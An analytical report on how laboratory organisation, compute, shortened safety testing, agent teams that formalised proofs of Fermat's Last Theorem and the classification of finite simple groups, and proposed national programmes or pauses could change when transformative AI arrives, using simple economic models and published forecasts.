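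Falcon 1 nearly became one of the forgotten failures. Its first three launches failed, each for a different reason, and Foust writes that a fourth failure could have put the company out of business. If each launch has a one-in-three chance of success, a company that can afford four launches has about a 20% chance of losing all four. Such a company would probably close before it built anything like Starship, and few people would study how it had tested its rockets.

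## Do AI laboratories have comparable ways of saving time?

AI laboratories make each new model in a training run, a long computation in which the model learns from data. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a laboratory cannot repeat one many times to find out what went wrong. NASA had a similar problem. A laboratory can try to save time by predicting the result of a run, shortening the tests before release, reorganising its staff or dividing work among AI agents. The comparisons with Apollo below are this report's own.

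### Small runs before a large one

AI laboratories train many small models and use the results to predict how a much larger one will perform. The small runs serve the same purpose as ground tests did for the Saturn V. They let laboratories skip most of the steps in a more cautious approach, which would be to train a series of models, each somewhat larger than the last, and wait for each result before starting the next run.

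What they predict best is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve as the amount of computation grows:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation, L is the loss, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Engineers estimate a, b and c from the small runs (b is negative). Suppose runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation have losses of 3, 2.5 and 2.25. These losses fit a c of 2, with the gap above 2 halving for each hundredfold increase in computation, so a run with a million units should reach 2.125.

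The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, and its success on a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Ten trial runs of that size would use at most 1% of the main run's computation. But on a test of whether a past bet had been sensible, earlier models had got worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Predicting a model's loss accurately therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what it can do.

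DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, came closer to all-up testing because it changed several things at once. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, used a new way to balance work between parts of the model, and trained the model to predict more than one word ahead. It tried these changes on models with roughly 16 billion and 230 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), then combined them in one with 671 billion. The main part of the training took less than two months, and engineers never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

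Adding the three changes one at a time at full size would have taken three such runs, or about four extra months. That is a rather unrealistic upper limit on the saving, since no laboratory would be likely to work that way when small runs are so much cheaper.

Small training runs don't reveal every problem. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, OpenAI staff who had trained GPT-4.5 said they began preparing about two years ahead and did a large trial run, but still started the main run with problems unsolved. One was a rare bug in standard software for adding numbers, which they tracked down during the run. Waiting until every problem was solved would have left the chips idle.

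*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a technical report from Meta, the owner of Facebook, describes a forecast of a benchmark score that extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold increase in computation and was only slightly too low. In April 2025 Meta announced a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, while it was still in training. The next month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta did use Behemoth to help train smaller models. Outsiders can't tell whether Behemoth's loss was worse than forecast, or whether the loss was as expected and the model still wasn't good enough. The second problem would be harder to prevent with more small runs.

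### Shorter tests before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after seven months of testing and improvement. Later models got much less time. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 for six months said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

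All-up testing relied on long ground tests instead of partial flights. A laboratory that cuts a test from six months to one week without replacing the lost testing learns less about its model. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. If automated tests find the same faults in less time, the comparison with ground testing is fair. To show this, someone would have to run the automated tests and the longer ones on the same model and compare the results. The newspaper reports contain no such comparison.

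Shorter safety tests clearly bring a release forward, by up to six months in the most extreme case, GPT-4, though the real saving is probably smaller because OpenAI was also improving the model during those months. They do much less to bring forward the next model, because engineers can prepare and start another training run while colleagues test the last one. Safety testing is therefore usually not on the critical path to more capable AI. It would be if a laboratory needed the income from a release to pay for the next run, or refused to start that run until the tests were complete.

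### Similar resources, different results

Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, so lack of money doesn't explain its trouble with Behemoth. That June it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August Meta divided the labs into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there, partly so that decisions would need fewer conversations.

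A year later, Meta was still behind. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Meta's October 2026 model, Muse Wonder, a score of 44 on its general index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's score doesn't cover the more powerful version, Muse Wonder Full.

This is weak evidence that reorganising fails. Meta reorganised because it was behind, so comparing it with the leaders can't separate the effects of the new structure from those of the problems that led to it. Meta also uses many of its chips for advertising and recommendations, so its spending is a poor measure of what its researchers could use. New managers also need time to hire people and start new runs. Still, a very large budget and a new structure together were not enough for Meta to catch up with the leaders within 16 months.

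Google's merger looks more successful. In April 2023 it combined its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been developing large models separately. The merged group announced Gemini that December, less than eight months later. Building one model instead of two requires only one set of large training runs, so pooling chips and people could well have saved time. But The Information had reported in March that the two groups were already working together on Gemini, and ChatGPT's success had given Google a strong reason to hurry even without a merger.

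Time savings are easier to see in construction. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. It used an empty factory instead of putting up a new building, and brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said such a project would normally take about four years, most of it planning, though he was praising a customer. The fast construction also had drawbacks for the neighbours. The Southern Environmental Law Center complained that xAI was running turbines without air permits, and the county did not grant permits until July 2025.

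xAI released Grok 3, trained at Colossus, in February 2025, less than two years after the company was founded. Chips were plainly on its critical path, because a new company had almost none. For a laboratory that already has enough chips and is short of good ideas, a data centre finished a year early would save much less than a year.

### Two proofs by teams of agents

AI agents are models that use software tools and work on a task by themselves, often for hours. In August 2026 a team of them wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and the agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models the agents ran on, says the work took 11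 days.

In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Axiom's work took 24 days, according to its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that stores a large proof as a network of statements, each linked to the smaller statements it depends on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, calls this network the platform's key idea. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could look up which pieces still needed work. The platform kept statements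 and proofs in separate files so that agents didn't interfere with one another's work.

The network also let agents work out of order, because an agent could prove a statement by assuming the smaller ones beneath it before anyone had proved those. This could save a lot of time. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a separate Tsinghua University project on parts of the classification, in which the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. At one hour per level, agents working strictly from the bottom up would need 19 days, however many there were. If they agreed on all the statements first, they could work on every level at once.

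This is concurrency, and it carries the same risk as building later Saturn Vs before the first had flown. If a statement near the bottom turns out to be false, the proofs that rely on it may be useless. So other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports several cases where this worked. On the ninth day an agent found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., and the team had corrected it and proved the whole branch by 12:54 p.m. On the last day one reviewer approved a false statement after arguing that it was true, but another agent caught the error by calculating an example before anyone had written a proof that used the statement.

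The agents were poor at estimating how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening. Another step, estimated at "weeks", took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. A PERT chart based on such estimates could easily have shown the wrong pacing item.

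The last open statement was proved at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, and within seconds the platform marked the whole theorem as proved. But it had checked each piece separately, so the next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. The day after that, they built the theorems as a single project to check that they fitted together and relied on no extra assumptions. Two independent checking programs then accepted the result. Assembly added only days, compared with the months NASA took to get the first complete Saturn V ready to fly, because the computer had already checked that each proof matched the statements around it.

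Because the agents worked separately, they duplicated a lot of code. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one in another file word for word, and one basic lemma (a small supporting theorem) appeared in more than 300 files. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. These problems matter little if the aim is to show that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to build on the code will have to spend some of the time the agents saved.

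### How Axiom divided the classification

Axiom relied more on people. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says engineers and mathematicians first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Lead agents broke up the hard arguments, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand the proof to another agent, and all the work went into one shared codebase. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

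The agents soon wrote code faster than Lean could recheck everything that depended on it. Checking had become the pacing item, so more agents would not have helped. Axiom's engineers built a system that stored finished checks across many machines, so that Lean didn't have to repeat them.

Axiom also found 34 significant places where the published record needed correction or a different argument. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the agents found a counterexample to a key claim. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the original classification. People devised a new approach based on a theory Solomon had published in 1976, and the agents proved the new theorem it required. Without experts who knew the field, the work might have taken much longer than 24 days.

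### How much of the speed came from organisation?

The table compares the two projects with a second proof of Fermat's theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes that proof.

| | First Fermat proof | Second Fermat proof | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 2 million | 43 million |
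| Starting plan | one-line goal; agents wrote the other statements | 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas | 108 milestones, about 380 tasks |
| Human direction | occasional advice on priorities | none during the run | a team of engineers and mathematicians |

The second Fermat team did not use Prove2Me. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and they tracked tasks and notes in an ordinary shared database. They finished about nine times faster than the first team and produced a third as much text. Having more agents does not explain all of that difference, because they also ran on a newer model and began with lemmas from the first proof. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart for lack of memory, disk space or processing power, so each of the 1,000 agents got its own small virtual machine.

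The failed early attempts are better evidence that organisation matters, since Anthropic credits the later success to the change of platform. We still can't tell how many months the change saved, because nobody knows how long the agents would have needed without it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human project on the same theorem, with funding from 2024 to 2029, but its schedule can't be used to estimate the saving either. In that phase his team plans to assume some deep results instead of proving them, and it writes code for other mathematicians to reuse. The Next Web reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing new about mathematics from the agents' proof, but a great deal about what can now be formalised.

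A few tests isolate the effect of coordination more directly. The Tsinghua team ran independent tasks in parallel but changed shared results one at a time, and worked 4.2 times faster than without parallel work. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin 2026) compares an old and a new way of coordinating agents that were building a database program from scratch. The new way gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost, though the company Cursor was testing its own system.

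In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues gave agents a shared folder for messages and set them unfamiliar puzzles. A team that communicated solved as many puzzles as a group four times its size whose agents worked alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. The agents had no assigned roles, so a hierarchy is not always necessary. But according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work well together when each treats the others like tools with clear inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived equals with separate goals.

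Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computation is scarce or there is no clear measure of progress. Lean provides such a measure for every small piece of a proof. Researchers developing a new AI model have a clear measure for their small runs, but they may have to wait months to learn whether an idea still works in a large run.

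## How far can organisation change when transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The gain from organisation is how many months earlier it would arrive if the work were better organised but the chips, money and scientific knowledge stayed the same. Researchers already wait for large runs to finish, so a better-organised staff might only start waiting for chips sooner.

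### A model with two inputs

The following model is only an illustration. AI research needs people's work and computing power for experiments, usually called compute. Let K be compute, L labour, and m how well a laboratory organises its labour, so that m = 2 means the same people get twice as much useful work done. If the two inputs matter equally and neither easily replaces the other, then:

Speed of research = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/(mL))

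With K, L and m all at 1, the speed is 1. Doubling m raises it to 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33, so six years of work take four and a half. If m grew without limit, the labour term would approach zero and the speed would approach 2, so better organisation of people could not bring the six years below three.

How much this changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher, where σ is the elasticity. The formula above has a σ of 0.5. For other values (except 0 and 1, which need their own formulas) it becomes:

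Speed = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5(mL)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how long six years of research would take with better-organised labour and the same compute.

| Elasticity | m up by 20% | m doubled | m up tenfold | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 4.5 years | 3.3 years | 2 |
| 1 | 5.5 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years | no limit |
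| 2.58 | 5.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.3 years | no limit |

A 20% improvement in researchers' productivity saves about six months unless the elasticity is close to zero. The elasticity matters a great deal for a tenfold improvement, but reorganising human researchers is very unlikely to achieve that. AI that does research might, so most of the dispute about elasticity is about automation.

### Can researchers replace chips?

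*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

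But bigger models may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of each such experiment was rising faster than the cost of researchers. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

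The same data therefore support both the top and the bottom row of the table. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the inputs were guesses. The researchers had only one reported figure for the split between research and training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research as on training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

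In their second version, managers can also get more from compute, not just from labour. The number of useful experiments depends on how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a laboratory learned to get the same answers from experiments half the size, it could run twice as many on the same chips. In the illustrative model, doubling what the laboratory gets from both compute and labour doubles the speed, whatever the elasticity.

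Papers from 2026 have not settled the number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether the experiments that matter must get bigger as the largest models do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI taking over tasks from human researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other inputs that could run short, including data and the compute needed to run the AI researchers.

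### Better methods or bigger computers

Faster research does not speed up AI progress by the same proportion, because models also improve when laboratories train them with more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of four or five a year, though one of its two uncertainty ranges runs from no gain to a factor of ten. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year.

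On these figures, methods and compute each contribute about half of progress, so speeding up research by a third speeds up progress by only a sixth. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling m would save about 10 months out of six years instead of 18 months, and a 20% improvement would save about three months.

Even that may give researchers too much credit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many better methods help mainly at large scale. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both gave larger gains as compute grew, so a laboratory with the same ideas but fewer chips would have gained less from them.

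The 88% is an extrapolation, though, and it covers 2017 to 2023, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did not have enough data to test whether gains depend on scale. Researchers also had to invent the transformer before they could get gains from it by adding compute.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

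The best recent evidence on elasticity comes from Anthropic, where AI already does much of the research work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company for 11 weeks in 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

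The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what doubling the pace of progress would require. Methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, labour would have to increase by the square of that speed-up, to between four and nine times as much. She raises this to perhaps ten times now, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.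 Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain in their own productivity, though people are poor judges of this.

In the illustrative model with an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast and overall progress about 2.1 times as fast, close to METR's main estimate. With an elasticity of 0.5, research becomes 1.8 times as fast and progress 1.4 times, which matches METR's lower figure. The public numbers are therefore consistent with compute setting a firm limit on research speed, but also with no such limit.

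They fit badly with an elasticity near zero, since extra labour would then have changed almost nothing. Davidson (2026) makes the same point in *Updates from METR report*, but thinks compute could still become the limit a bit later.

None of this measures good management, because most of the extra labour came from AI, but it does change what managers should focus on. In the 0.5 case with ten times the original labour, doubling m speeds up research by only 5%, because people and agents are mostly waiting for experiments. Doubling what the laboratory learns from each unit of compute speeds it up by 83%. The practices most likely to save months would then be choosing experiments well and predicting large runs from small ones.

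### Forecasts and their critics

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted strongly to METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone closer to transformative AI, will arrive before 2028.

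They argue that automation compounds because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. This continues only if the extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this balance in three areas of AI research, where anything above 1 means progress keeps accelerating. But Whitfill and Wu show that with fixed compute and an elasticity below 1, acceleration would eventually stop unless ideas were getting easier to find, which they consider implausible.

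The group's forecasts have moved a lot. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report.

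Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. A forecast that moves by a year within a few months is a poor baseline for detecting whether a reorganisation saved three months.

Trends in what models can do support the forecasters more than trends in chips do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long people needed, doubled every four months.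 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, those runs must take an ever larger share of the world's chips or last longer, which can't continue indefinitely. The same trend would give a laboratory with good experiments a larger advantage over one that merely has a lot of staff.

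Other critics doubt that success on tests carries over to research. METR's recent tests included tasks that require judgement, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. This comparison is a good reason to distrust claims that AI can already handle projects of a particular length. It is weaker evidence on whether AI is speeding up research, since AI can still save a lot of time across many short tasks.

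Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

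In medicine, their example of a limit outside the laboratory, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. On this view, the critical path to transformative AI, as opposed to very capable AI, includes work by hospitals, regulators and ordinary companies. Finishing a model six months early might then change the date very little, while a faster way to test drugs could bring it forward by years in medicine. So organisation matters more on their account than on the forecasters', but this is mostly the organisation of work outside AI laboratories.

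Narayanan makes a related argument about research. He thinks AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves humans with the work between those tasks and makes them the bottleneck. He points out that AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies without a huge increase in what software does for its users. METR's estimate is some evidence against him, because it measures how much models improve, not how much code is written, but it mainly covers tasks with clear answers.

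### A Manhattan Project for AI

The most ambitious proposal for reorganising AI research is to put it under one national programme. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by around 2026 or 2027 Washington would be asking whether it needed such a project.

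Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated what such a project would gain. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8% of American GDP during Apollo. The same share today would be $244 billion a year, twice the equivalent for the Manhattan Project. Three years of spending at that level would buy enough chips for a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by the end of 2027, which they put about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could supply it by giving the project priority.

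Most of that gain would come from collecting the chips in one place and using them together for 100 days, rather than from new money. Berg and Ho note that the sum is in line with what American companies were already on course to spend on AI chips. They estimate that pooling alone, with the usual share of chips going to the largest run, would multiply the compute of the biggest project by four or five. If compute grows fourfold a year, that equals slightly more than one year of growth.

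Only the year gained by pooling compute is clearly due to organisation. The second year depends on giving a single training run the chips that would otherwise serve customers and test new ideas, which could slow later research. If compute accounts for about half of progress, one year's growth in compute brings transformative AI forward by about six months. Pooling the laboratories' researchers could bring it further forward if they stopped repeating one another's experiments.

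Merging would also take time. Berg and Ho warn that developers have to test methods at intermediate sizes before a much larger run, and that extra money does little to speed this testing up. A single programme might also settle on one approach too early. That danger is greater in AI than it was in Apollo if nobody yet knows what has to be built. Several competing laboratories waste effort on duplicate runs, but they give the field more chances to find a method that works.

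Such a programme could aim at security as well as speed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement on the grounds that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the leading laboratories. Vetting staff and restricting who can see results would probably slow research, at least at first. Supporters could still think the delay worthwhile if these measures kept rivals from copying the work. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts most of Aschenbrenner's assumptions about AI but denies that a state takeover follows from them.

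### Slowing down on purpose

Organisation can delay AI by more than it can speed it up. In the illustrative model with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling m shortens the six years by a year and a half, while halving it adds three years. The delay also has no limit, because a rule that stopped research completely would delay the result for as long as the rule lasted.

Only one of the competing developers has to succeed for transformative AI to arrive, so the first to finish sets the date, whereas the Moon landing had to wait for the last part of the vehicle to be ready. If a leading laboratory pauses alone, the date slips at most until the next one gets there. Better organisation at a slower laboratory changes the date only if that laboratory overtakes the leader. One laboratory near the front can therefore bring the date forward by itself, but a longer delay requires an agreement among all of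 them.

Required audits need not delay research much. If each year's audit halted a laboratory's work for a month, six years of work would take about six and a half months longer. Like safety tests, audits that overlap with work on the next model take up staff and chips but don't halt that work. Reserving 5% of research compute for them would add about two months to six years of research at an elasticity of 0.5. An audit that can forbid the next training run could cause a much longer delay, but only when it finds something wrong, and then the delay is intended.

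Pauses would change the arrival date more than changes in management would. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it nearly triples in six, so even a short delay would make a considerable difference to how capable AI is at a given date.

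A pause in AI research can delay transformative AI by less than the length of the pause. Suppose governments stop all AI research for a year while factories keep making chips. Developers would lose a year of better methods but restart with an extra year's hardware. If methods and hardware each account for half of progress, and developers can use the new chips at once, the pause would delay transformative AI by about six months. The delay would be longer if developers had to work up to larger training runs gradually. A pause that banned only large runs might cause a shorter delay, because researchers could continue with small experiments, while one that stopped all research and also limited chip production could delay transformative AI by the full year.

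Some of the people who would have to agree to a slowdown have said they are willing. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk now back calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. A company in the lead could gain from rules that kept every company in its current position, so there is reason to examine the terms of an agreement carefully. A self-interested promise can still hold, though, if others can verify that it is being kept.

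Narayanan would regulate AI that improves itself without human involvement, rather than the amount of compute. Keeping people involved would preserve oversight but also a bottleneck, and the delay would depend on how much of the work had to wait for them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can give people valuable time to shape the technology, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons AI might depart from its current trend, along with a change of mood among investors, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.
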